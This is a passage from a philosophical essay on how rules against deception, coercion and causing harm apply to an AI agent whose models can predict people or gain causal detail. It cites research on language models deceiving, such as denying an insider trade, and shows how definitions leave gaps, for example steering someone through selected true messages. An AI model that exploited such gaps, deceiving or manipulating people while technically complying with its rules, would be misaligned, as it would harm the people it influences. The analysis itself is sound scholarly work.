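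These seem to me good replies to the experiments, but Morse's opponent John Humbach relies on a more general argument.

 

In *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?*, Humbach (2019) accepts that people have mental states but denies that those states make them act. He argues that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the brain accounts for every bodily movement and intentions have no causal role. He compares the mind to the picture on a television, which depends on the electronics but can't change them. In a companion article, *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy* (2019), he argues that people commit a well-known fallacy when they infer mental causes only because acts tend to follow intentions.

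Defenders of mental causation can reply that an intention just is a physical state of the brain, so it can cause things as other physical states do. Humbach answers that such an intention would result from causes that predate the person's birth by a long time, so it couldn't make the act her own in the way blame requires. Morse rejects that conclusion. He thinks people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes determine all of it, as long as they can respond to reasons. So they disagree about what blame requires as well as about what brains do.

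A prohibition doesn't depend on settling that. On Humbach's view, the victim of a fraud still has a false belief. The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to act intentionally, and if this means that an intention must cause the act, then on his view no act qualifies. But Humbach allows people to keep saying "I did it because I intended to" to refer to brain states that they experienced as intentions. On that reading, the rule covers the same acts as before. Humbach wants to change how society treats offenders, and he expects it to keep restraining dangerous people as a regrettable necessity, without claiming that they deserve to suffer.

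### Definitions that do without belief

Biologists have long described animals as deceptive without settling what the animals believe. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception in a way that covers such cases. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. It is deceptive if the sender systematically benefits from the misinformation and the receiver is harmed by it. The probabilities come from how often each signal occurs with each state, so the definition doesn't require either animal to have beliefs.

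Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, among others, have argued that this definition is flawed. One difficulty is that it counts too much as misinformation. Suppose a gearbox is equally likely to be sound, worn or broken, and is in fact worn. A mechanic truthfully reports that it isn't broken. The probability that it is worn rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does the probability that it is sound, so the report counts as misinformation even though it brings the owner closer to the truth.

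The definition also leaves out cases that a rule against deception should cover. A doctor who tells a comforting lie for the patient's benefit does not gain by making the patient worse off. If every dealer wound back every odometer to the same figure, that figure would no longer raise the probability of low mileage, so it would carry no misinformation. But it would still fool a buyer who was new to the market.

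Recent work on AI has borrowed from this tradition, but its definitions often rely on mental states more than they seem to. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition drops the sender's intention but still requires both parties to have beliefs. It also doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false, so the prisoner in Sartre's story, whose guards spare his life, has deceived them by this definition but not by the traditional one.

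*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can affect the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition doesn't refer to beliefs, but it leaves open whether a true statement can misrepresent the truth. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by contrast, requires more evidence about the deceiver's mind, because it counts an agent as deceiving only if the agent privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else.

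In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues offered a more precise substitute that defines belief by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates it and adapts it to algorithms. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ in this sense, φ is false, and S does not believe φ. Intention is defined similarly. S intentionally causes an outcome if S would have been just as content with some other policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

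Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why some condition of this kind is needed. Suppose a machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit, but the effect on the listener plays no part in producing the denial. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods that a language model could tell. Denying an insider trade it made would protect the profit, while admitting to one it didn't make would bring no such advantage. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading people affects its choice.

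In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking behaviour could arise without such a mechanism, but that changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for a deceptive answer. An observer could run these causal tests without first deciding whether the model has beliefs in the human sense. Like Ward's definition, though, the tests require statements that are true or false, so they wouldn't work in Churchland's most radical scenario.

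### A true but misleading remark

Suppose a dealer is selling a car whose gearbox began to slip in the autumn. When a buyer asks about the gearbox, the dealer says, truthfully, that the last owner drove the car to Spain and back the summer before without any trouble. He doesn't mention that it has slipped since.

Ruth concludes that the gearbox is sound and buys the car. The dealer hasn't lied, but he has deceived her on the traditional definition because he intentionally caused her to have a false belief. He has also deceived her on Ward's definition. Ruth acts as she would if she had watched a mechanic find the gearbox sound, and she would have walked away if the mechanic had found it failing. The dealer avoids driving the car himself, so he doesn't act as though the gearbox is sound. If the sale had been certain whatever he said, he would have been just as content to say nothing, so he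 influenced her decision intentionally.

Ivan hears the same remark and forms the same false belief, but he wants the car only for its doors and would pay the same price either way. The dealer has deceived him too on the traditional definition, but not on Ward's, because nothing Ivan does depends on the state of the gearbox.

Nora is more suspicious. The dealer's remark raises her estimate of the chance that the gearbox is sound from 25% to 50%, which is good enough for her at the price. If a friend asked her whether the gearbox was sound, she would say she didn't know. On the traditional definition, the dealer hasn't deceived her unless her estimate counts as a false belief. On Ward's definition he has, because she buys the car, as she would if she had seen that the gearbox was sound, and she wouldn't have bought it if she had seen that it was failing.

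So the substitute definition excludes Ivan's case and includes Nora's. Someone who thinks deception is wrong because it leaves people with false beliefs will see the exclusion of Ivan's case as a serious defect, whereas someone who cares mainly about people's control over their own decisions may think Nora's case is more important. An agent could avoid everything that counts as deception under either definition, as long as its model still included beliefs.

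Ward's definition can also classify the same case differently when the model changes. Nora counts as deceived in a model where her only decision is whether to buy the car. Suppose a more detailed model includes her decision to pay extra for a gearbox warranty, which she wouldn't have done if she had seen that the gearbox was sound. In this model she doesn't act as though she had observed a sound gearbox, so on Ward's definition the dealer hasn't deceived her, even though his remark and her state of mind are the same in both models.

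## Coercion if choices can be predicted

A rule against coercion depends on the concept of choice, much as a rule against deception depends on the concept of belief. An agent that predicts people accurately may come to model their choices as outputs that follow from inputs, and may find that it can select the inputs. The rule then forbids different things under different accounts of coercion.

### Threats, baselines and power

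Most recent accounts start from a paper that Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A;
- P tells Q that if she does A, he will bring about something that makes doing A less attractive to her than not doing it;
- Q finds this credible;
- Q does not do A, and part of her reason is to make it less likely that P will do what he announced.

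Q's choice can be caused and still meet these conditions, as long as she has reasons for it and P's announcement is one of them. The conditions don't cover direct force, so a kidnapper who carries someone to a car hasn't coerced her in Nozick's sense.

Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing the outcome that the recipient of a proposal likes less with the "normal or natural or expected" course of events. He saw that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his example, an owner beats his slave every day, and one day proposes to spare him if he does some task. This is an offer relative to the predicted baseline, because the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because he should not be beaten at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

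Harry Frankfurt proposed a different comparison in 1973. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his paper, his *subtraction baseline* is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Withholding a benefit can also be a threat if the proposer has the other person in his power, meaning that she can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, she needs it to avoid becoming much worse off, and he demands something unfair in return. A drug supplier who will sell to a dependent addict only if the addict beats somebody up is making this kind of threat.

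Frankfurt also thought that most threats don't coerce. Someone who hands over her wallet because it is sensible to do so acts under duress, but the decision is still hers. A threat coerces her only if it arouses a desire that she can't resist and would prefer not to be moved by. The threat of a bee sting might do this to someone with a pathological terror of bees. Offers can also coerce on this view. One of Frankfurt's examples is a man who despises his own longing for fame but can't turn down an offer of it. Few other philosophers think that a threat must overpower the will to count as coercion.

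Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects that such accounts focus on the pressure a victim feels and take for granted whatever enables someone to apply it. He had pointed out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that Nozick's conditions on the coercer could also fit a bookseller who raises his prices. Anderson instead defines coercion as using, or threatening to use, the power to stop someone from doing a wide range of things, for example by killing, injuring or confining her. Imprisonment is therefore a standard case of coercion, and a law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder without it. Anderson suggests that the power to shut someone out of banking and credit could also count.

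### When the predictor makes an event expected

The slave case shows how a coercer's own habits can change the predicted baseline. Suppose that being left alone is worth 0 to Q and a beating is worth −10. Before any announcement, P beats her with probability *q* if she doesn't do some task, so her baseline is −10*q*. P then announces that he will certainly beat her unless she does the task. If she refuses, she gets −10, which is 10(1 − *q*) below the baseline. Measured against this baseline, the announcement is a serious threat from a stranger, with *q* near 0, but no threat from an owner with *q* = 1. An agent whose rule used only this baseline could make its threats permissible by first harming people routinely.

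A more accurate prediction can make a robber's proposal look less like a threat. Nozick's test compares the proposal with what normally happens to people who keep their valuables. If a robber works the same street every night and shoots everyone who refuses him, an accurate forecast is that he will shoot anyone there who keeps her valuables. Compared with that forecast, his proposal leaves his next victim no worse off.

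Nozick's full account avoids this result by switching to the moral baseline, which the victim prefers. But the agent then needs a view of what people owe one another, which predictive skill can't supply. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the leading defence of a moral baseline, accepts this. On his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces only if she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. Critics reply that some rightful threats also coerce. Kiener's *Coercion*, an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives their example of a police officer who threatens to shoot a man unless he drops his gun.

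Frankfurt's baseline removes the proposer's influence, but the agent has to decide how much of it to remove. The slave still gets his daily beating if the agent removes only today's proposal, but not if it removes everything the owner has ever done. Removing everything can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a company has heated a remote house for ten years and threatens in January to stop unless the tenant withdraws a complaint. Without the company she might never have had heating, so the subtraction baseline alone makes this an offer. Frankfurt can still call it a threat because the company has her in its power, but only if the demand is unfair, which is again a moral judgment.

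### A message chosen from a thousand

Suppose a company wants to buy Hanna's orchard. Its prediction system drafts a thousand messages offering the same fair price. All of them are true, and none would leave her with a false belief. The system estimates that her probability of agreeing is about 0.2 for most of the messages, but 0.97 for one that dwells on how tired she was after the last harvest. The company sends her that message, and she agrees to sell.

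| Account | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, predicted baseline | Whether refusing leaves her worse off than she would expect | Not coercion: she would keep the orchard, as she expected |
| Nozick, moral baseline | Whether refusing leaves her worse off than she should be | Not coercion: the company owes her no sale |
| Frankfurt | Whether she can't resist the desire that moves her, and would rather not be moved by it | Depends on how the message works |
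| Anderson | Whether the company uses or threatens to use a power to disable her | Not coercion: nothing happens to her if she refuses |

On Frankfurt's account, the probability of 0.97 doesn't determine whether the company coerced Hanna. Most people would accept a free upgrade to a better seat with a probability at least that high, and nobody thinks their desire for it is irresistible. The company has coerced Hanna if its message aroused a dread of old age that she can't control and wishes she didn't have, but not if she is glad that the message made her face how tired she is. To apply Frankfurt's account, the system would need to model what Hanna thinks of her own motives as well as what she will do.

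The verdicts would change if the company did more than send a message. If it also threatened to cut off the orchard's only water supply, which it controlled, Hanna would face a threat when measured against the moral baseline, and probably on Anderson's account too. David Zimmerman, who thinks offers can coerce, would ask whether the company had kept other buyers away from her.

On nearly every account, the company does not coerce Hanna, which may seem worrying. Suppose the same system could also find an honest message against selling that lowered the probability to 0.04. Hanna's answer would then depend almost entirely on which answer the company wanted, even though every sentence she read was true. Philosophers usually call this kind of influence manipulation, and Kiener separates it from coercion, but a few philosophers count some of it as coercion. Kiener mentions a scheme in El Paso in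 which researchers put mirrors inside shopping carts to make people more aware of their weight as they bought food. One philosopher argues that the shame this causes could make it coercive. But on the main accounts, an agent could steer Hanna either way without breaking a rule against coercion, so people who object to that need a separate rule against manipulation.

### Pereboom's four cases

An agent that models every choice as a caused output might conclude that the concept of coercion no longer usefully distinguishes some acts from others. If it defines coercion as making someone choose through causes she doesn't control, then a friend who recommends a film coerces her, and the prohibition on coercion forbids nearly all contact with people. The agent could instead define coercion as overriding a free choice, but if no choice is free, even a robber coerces nobody and the prohibition forbids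 nothing.

Derk Pereboom has given the best-known argument that it makes no difference to a person's freedom whether the causes of his choice include a manipulator. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets it out. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons, in four different cases:

1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that this will lead him to decide on murder.
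2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything.

In all four cases Plum meets the conditions for free will proposed by *compatibilists*, who think it is possible in a deterministic world. He acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and can understand moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

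*Hard-line* replies accept that the cases are alike but deny that Plum lacks responsibility in the first. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) describes how Michael McKenna reverses the argument. McKenna says an open-minded person should start undecided about whether the ordinary Plum of the fourth case is responsible and, since the cases are alike, should end up undecided about the first. *Soft-line* replies look for a difference between the cases. The usual worry is that Pereboom's defenders can always invent a new case without that difference.

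Even if Pereboom is right that Plum doesn't deserve blame, the rule against coercion still forbids some acts and permits others, because it concerns what other people may do to Plum. In the first case somebody pressed a button to make him a murderer, and in the fourth nobody did. One can think Plum is equally blameless in both and still forbid pressing the button.

### Whether prediction and manipulation are special

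In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias dispute an assumption behind cases like the second, that a manipulator could guarantee a decision decades in advance. The manipulator would have to predict the decision perfectly, and they argue that deterministic laws don't make this possible in a universe like ours, because no information travels faster than light. Suppose you topple the first of 5,000 dominoes, and the last is due to switch on a sign 500 seconds later. As you do, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation disables the switch just before the last domino reaches it. You couldn't have known about the flare when you started, even if you knew everything that could have affected you by then. Similarly, a goddess who designs an embryo so that the resulting man will steal a wallet in thirty years can't rule out that a message from aliens thirty light-years away will keep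 him at home watching the news.

Pereboom's defenders can reply that the manipulator might live outside the universe, or might just be lucky. Deery and Nahmias answer that putting the manipulator outside the universe adds something to determinism, and that a lucky manipulator is no longer in control. But they concede that some predictions about the near future might succeed, and the company needs only a near-future prediction. If Hanna answers within a minute, only unforeseen events within about 18 million kilometres could interfere. A prediction with a probability of 0.97 also allows for some unforeseen events.

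Their account of control is more useful here than their limit on prediction. Ordinary causes contribute to what people do, but a manipulator considers several interventions, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one that gets her what she wants. The company did this to Hanna with a thousand messages. An agent can draw this distinction even if it models every choice as a caused output, so it can't claim that the company is doing the same thing as the friend who recommends a film.

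Buckareff thinks the difference lies in who guides the process of deciding. He starts from an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the movements that carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but most philosophers deny that he moved it, because the outcome was up to someone else. Buckareff thinks the first Plum case has the same structure. Plum starts to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the process to the end they want, so he doesn't make the decision. In the fourth case nobody else intervenes, and Plum guides the process himself.

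Buckareff's argument covers only direct manipulation, so it doesn't apply to the second and third cases. It probably doesn't apply to Hanna either, because the company gave her something to respond to, as any letter-writer does, and she deliberated for herself.

Nozick's account also doesn't cover the button in the first Plum case, because the neuroscientists propose nothing to Plum. So an agent that learned to change people's decisions by stimulating their brains could do this without breaking a rule that used Nozick's conditions. A rule based on Anderson's account would be more likely to forbid it, because he counts physically manipulating a person's body as force, and force can coerce without a threat.

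### Choice at its own level

The idea that causation is coercion also depends on seeing laws of nature as forces. *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael 2007) argues that this is a mistake. Deterministic laws relate the state of the whole universe at one time to its state at another. In Newtonian physics, later states determine earlier ones as strictly as earlier states determine later ones, yet nobody concludes that tomorrow's events force us to act as we do today. Ismael thinks we get the idea of compulsion from our experience of pushing and pulling things, and wrongly read it into the laws.

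She also points out that a decision makes itself true. Evidence can't settle for Hanna whether she will decide to sell, because whatever she decides will be correct. Even if she learned about the 0.97, she would still have to decide. Her decision is a free variable for her, though not for the company.

The same reasoning applies to the predictor's own decisions. The company's system chose a message by comparing what Hanna would do after each of a thousand. It could have made the same comparison for sending nothing, so a system that plans this way can also use Frankfurt's baseline of what would have happened without its intervention. This holds even if the system models the entire universe, although Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, remarks that causality disappears from such a model because nobody is left outside to intervene. The system's prediction of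 what Hanna would have done without a message may still depend on how much detail its causal model includes.

The philosopher Christian List defends choice in a different way, most fully in his 2019 book *Why Free Will Is Real*. He argues that people can have alternatives at the level of psychology even if physics leaves none. Suppose a thousand possible physical states of Hanna's brain all fit one psychological description, with the same beliefs, desires and memories of the harvest. Each physical state has only one future, but 970 of them lead her to agree and 30 lead her to refuse, so her psychological state has two possible futures. List holds that "she could have refused" is a claim about the psychological level and is true at that level.

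An incompatibilist will object that Hanna was in only one of those thousand states, and that in that state she couldn't have refused. List answers that this mixes the two levels, since a statement about what a person can do isn't about her exact physical state. Much of the dispute is over whether that answers the objection or changes the subject. His defence also depends on psychological states leaving more than one choice open. If a system could predict every choice with certainty from people's beliefs and desires alone, that would be strong evidence that psychological states leave only one open.

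A rule against coercion may require only that psychological descriptions capture real patterns, in Dennett's sense, even if they leave only one choice open. In purely physical terms, a robber's demand and a friend's advice are both sounds that change what a brain does next. The difference between them appears only in a model that includes what the listener wants and what will happen to her if she refuses.

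### Experiments on perfect prediction

Some scientists claim that perfect prediction from brain activity would show most people that they lack free will. Researchers have tested whether people draw that conclusion. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of these experiments, describes an early scenario in which a supercomputer deduces, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on a particular day in 2195. In a pilot study, some participants rejected the scenario as impossible because they thought Jeremy must have free will.

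*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) used scenarios about future brain scanners. In the first experiment, neuroscientists in one scenario could perfectly predict every decision from earlier brain activity, and in another they could also manipulate decisions. Most participants still attributed free will and responsibility when the neuroscientists only predicted decisions, but not when they manipulated them. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, which stressed that mental activity is physical, and in a third, which replaced the neuroscientists with mind-readers.

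Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, reran the first experiment with the original wording and counted the answers of 102 participants. In one version, neuroscientists correctly predict that Jill will vote for Green for governor, and 94% of the participants who read it said that she chose freely. In the other, the neuroscientists make her vote for Black, and 100% of those who read it said that she didn't choose freely.

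Rose and colleagues doubted that the first group had accepted the story. They asked whether Jill could still have voted for somebody else after the predictive brain activity occurred. Among participants who thought she chose freely, 69% said yes, compared with 12% of those who thought the manipulated Jill wasn't free. In the same two groups, 84% and 21% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of how she was going to vote. In a second experiment with 89 participants, a statistical analysis suggested that judging Jill free led people to think she could have decided otherwise, rather than the reverse. Rose and colleagues concluded that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story, so their answers don't show that they think free will is compatible with perfect prediction.

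That conclusion may be too strong. Someone who says that Jill could have voted for another candidate may only mean that she would have done so if she had wanted to, which doesn't contradict the prediction. The questions don't distinguish this reading from the one Rose and colleagues have in mind. On either reading, participants treated prediction and manipulation very differently. But neither version of the story resembles Hanna's situation, in which a company used its predictions to steer her without directly manipulating her brain.

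## Causing harm when the causal model gains detail

An agent following a rule against causing harm has to work out which events its acts cause, and the answer depends on which variables its causal model contains. An act that counts as causing harm in a simple model can stop counting as such in a more detailed one, or the reverse, even if both models make the same predictions.

### Two rocks and a bottle

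Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't. Under the usual legal test, an act causes damage only if the damage would not have happened *but for* the act. Neither throw passes this test, because either would have broken the bottle without the other.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* that handles such cases. It relies on a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with equations that show how each variable's value depends on the others or on factors outside the model. To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, one makes an *intervention*, setting the variable for her throw to "no" and leaving the other equations unchanged.

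In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, put forward, an event or combination of events X = x is a cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened;
2. the outcome would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while some set W of other variables (possibly empty) kept their actual values;
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

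If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

The coarse model has three variables, for whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), and one equation, BS = ST or BT. The bottle still shatters if only one throw is removed, but not if both are. The two throws together are therefore the cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Earlier versions of the definition also let the variables in W take values they didn't actually have, so one could suppose that Billy hadn't thrown, and they counted each throw as a cause by itself. All these versions treat Suzy and Billy alike.

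The finer model adds variables for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH) and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact (BH):

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock didn't hit the intact bottle, so BH is "no". If BH is held at that value and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. His throw is therefore neither a cause nor part of one, which means he breaks a rule against causing damage in the coarse model but not in the finer one.

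The finer model is probably the better guide, since it includes a fact about the collision that the coarse one omits. But no experiment that varied only the throwing would distinguish the two models. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern calls a model a *conservative extension* of another if it adds variables but gives the same results for every intervention on the old ones. An agent could adopt such an extension, find its old predictions unchanged, and fail to notice that its rule against causing harm now forbids different acts.

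### Choosing the variables

Adding a variable to a causal model can change what counts as a cause, even if the variable doesn't record which event came first. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. In the simplest model, each is part of a cause. Halpern then adds a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", which is "no" because there was lightning. If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. If we remove the match instead, the forest still burns, so the arsonist is no longer part of a cause.

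Halpern defends this result. He thinks a modeller who adds only that variable cares only whether lightning started the fire. That may suit a meteorologist, but it also helps the arsonist, whose match no longer counts as a cause. If the model gains two more variables, for "lightning without a match" and "both together", the match becomes a cause in its own right. Across the three models, the match goes from part of a cause to no cause to a full cause, even though the forest burns under the same conditions in each.

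Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had worried about this kind of reversal in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011). They argue that the world determines the equations once a modeller has picked the variables, but that it doesn't determine a uniquely correct set of variables. If a verdict eventually stopped changing as variables were added, that would be a strong reason to accept it, but if it kept alternating, a lawyer could fairly object to any model the other side chose.

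Halpern requires that it be possible to intervene on any variable a modeller adds. This excludes some tricks but not the arsonist's, because a match dropped in a forest can go out. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives another example, in which adding a variable derived from two existing ones leaves the model logically equivalent, but something that was a cause no longer counts as one.

Under a newer definition, from *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), something causes an effect if the effect depends on it in at least one structural simplification of the true model. Whether something is a cause then depends on the true model, not on the model the agent uses. But an agent can only apply the definition to its best guess at the true model, and an ontology shift changes that guess.

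### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea that harm makes someone worse off than she would otherwise have been into a formula. If an agent does *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the affected person's utility and ā is a *default action*. The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the default action, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Only outcomes that would have been better for her count.

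Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the results are:

| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment (expected harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
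| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of treatment 2 is 0.1 rather than 0.2 because half of the patients it kills would have died anyway. An agent that maximises recoveries is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent subtract a multiple of the harm from its utility, so that it prefers treatment 1. Like the penalty considered for the robot in the corridor, this subtraction would not work as a constraint.

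The causal model doesn't specify the default action against which harm is measured. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the expected harm is 0 when the default is no treatment and 0.3 when the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, and think the context usually makes it clear.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility *d* instead of a default action. On their definition, X = x harms a person if

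- H1: the outcome o is worth less to her than the default, u(o) < d; and
- H2: X = x rather than some alternative x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition,

- H3: the outcome that would really have followed x′ is worth at least as much as o.

They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The injury leaves him at 0.5, hitting the stationary car would have left him at 0, and no injury is worth 1. If the default is 1, the verdict depends on the model:

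| What the model contains | Did swerving harm Bob? |
|---|---|
| Whether the car swerves, and how Bob fares | No: the only alternative is worse |
| Also which obstacle the car hits | Yes, but not strictly |
| Also the option of alerting Bob, who would have avoided both obstacles | Yes, strictly |

In the second model, we can remove the swerve while keeping "hits the stationary car" at its actual value, "no". Bob then escapes unhurt, which satisfies H2 even though this combination couldn't have happened. Bob and the manufacturer may disagree about whether the third model is right, because they disagree about his driving.

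The default utility matters as much as the variables. If it were 0.5, H1 would fail and the car would not have harmed Bob in any of the three models. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. In their view, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage and don't expect there to be a single correct model or default.

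Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing it was the default action, there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' formula. Richens and colleagues answer that "no treatment" is the natural default there. In their own example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer didn't. The officer could not have saved the soldier, but under Beckers and colleagues' definition he harmed him, because a rescue would have worked if the first sniper's shot is held at its actual value, "not fired".

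The basic formula of Richens and colleagues has an advantage for an agent whose model may change. In a deterministic model, it compares only what happened with what would have happened after the default action, and a conservative extension changes neither. Under this formula, however, neither Suzy nor Billy causes harm, and neither does a thief who robs someone moments before another thief would have. To count the first thief's act as harmful, Richens and colleagues measure harm along selected causal paths and ignore her effect on the second thief. Those paths exist only in a model detailed enough to include them, so the verdict again depends on the variables. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom, though their own definition allows similar freedom in choosing the variables.

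### Same predictions, different harm

The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 also assumes that the treatment is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it as patients who would have died. The harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have recovered. Recovery rates can't confirm the assumption, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

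*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) uses simulated patients to show that causal models with the same predictions can imply very different amounts of harm. Each patient receives one of two treatments and passes through one of three equally likely states of health. Under either treatment, half the patients in each state have a bad outcome. One model can imply that switching treatments harms nobody, while another implies that it harms a third of patients. Both models give the same figures for how many patients reach each state under each treatment and how those patients fare, and differ only on how the same patient would have done under the other treatment.

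*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision, using the AI's own internal model. Two systems that make identical forecasts could therefore classify different decisions as harmful. This makes it hard to check what an AI system's rule against harm forbids.

One response is to assess harm across a population instead of for each individual. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a reply to the 2022 paper with almost the same title, contrasts the usual definition with *interventionist harm*, which compares average utility across a population. A trial can measure these averages, and by this standard neither treatment is harmful, since both raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. But the definition lets gains to some patients cancel the deaths of others. Anyone who accepts Nozick's reason for constraints, that people lead separate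 lives, would reject this definition as the basis for a prohibition. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still compares outcomes for each individual, and counts a person as harmed if an action that works better on average leaves her worse off than the alternative would.

### Physics without causes

Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that physics has no use for causes. As Ismael explains, Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and recommended replacing the notion of cause with physical laws that connect states of the whole universe.

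A rule against causing harm would then forbid either nothing or far too much. If nothing causes anything, no act causes harm. If "causes" comes to mean "is part of a state of the universe that determines", then a sneeze in Lisbon would count as causing a later death in Oslo, and so would everything else that happened at the same moment as the sneeze.

Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that agents need causal information to choose what to do. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so bad breath predicts cancer, but curing bad breath doesn't prevent cancer. *Interventionists* such as Pearl build on this, holding that one thing causes another if changing the first from outside, with its links to its own causes cut, would change the second. On their view, causal relations are real at the level where one can intervene on part of the world, even though they don't appear in the fundamental laws.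 Ismael, more modestly, thinks causal relations appear only from the perspective of an agent inside the world, and that an observer outside it would need only correlations.

A prohibition applies to agents who choose, so it holds on either view. A poisoner relies on the causal link between arsenic and death, just as a fraudster relies on deceiving the buyer, so she can't later cite Russell to show that she caused nothing. But the interventionist reply doesn't settle which variables to use. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl themselves call the choice of model ultimately subjective.

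### When every act contributes to a death

Suppose an agent runs a delivery service under a rule never to cause a death. Its old model covers collisions, so the agent complies by driving carefully. Its new model predicts what happens to everyone in the city. If a van leaves at 9:00, it delays a bus by four seconds, a passenger misses her connection, and three weeks later she is killed crossing a road when a lorry's brakes fail. If the van leaves at 9:01, she lives but a cyclist dies. If it stays in the depot, somebody else dies. Whatever the agent does, someone dies who would have lived if it had done something else.

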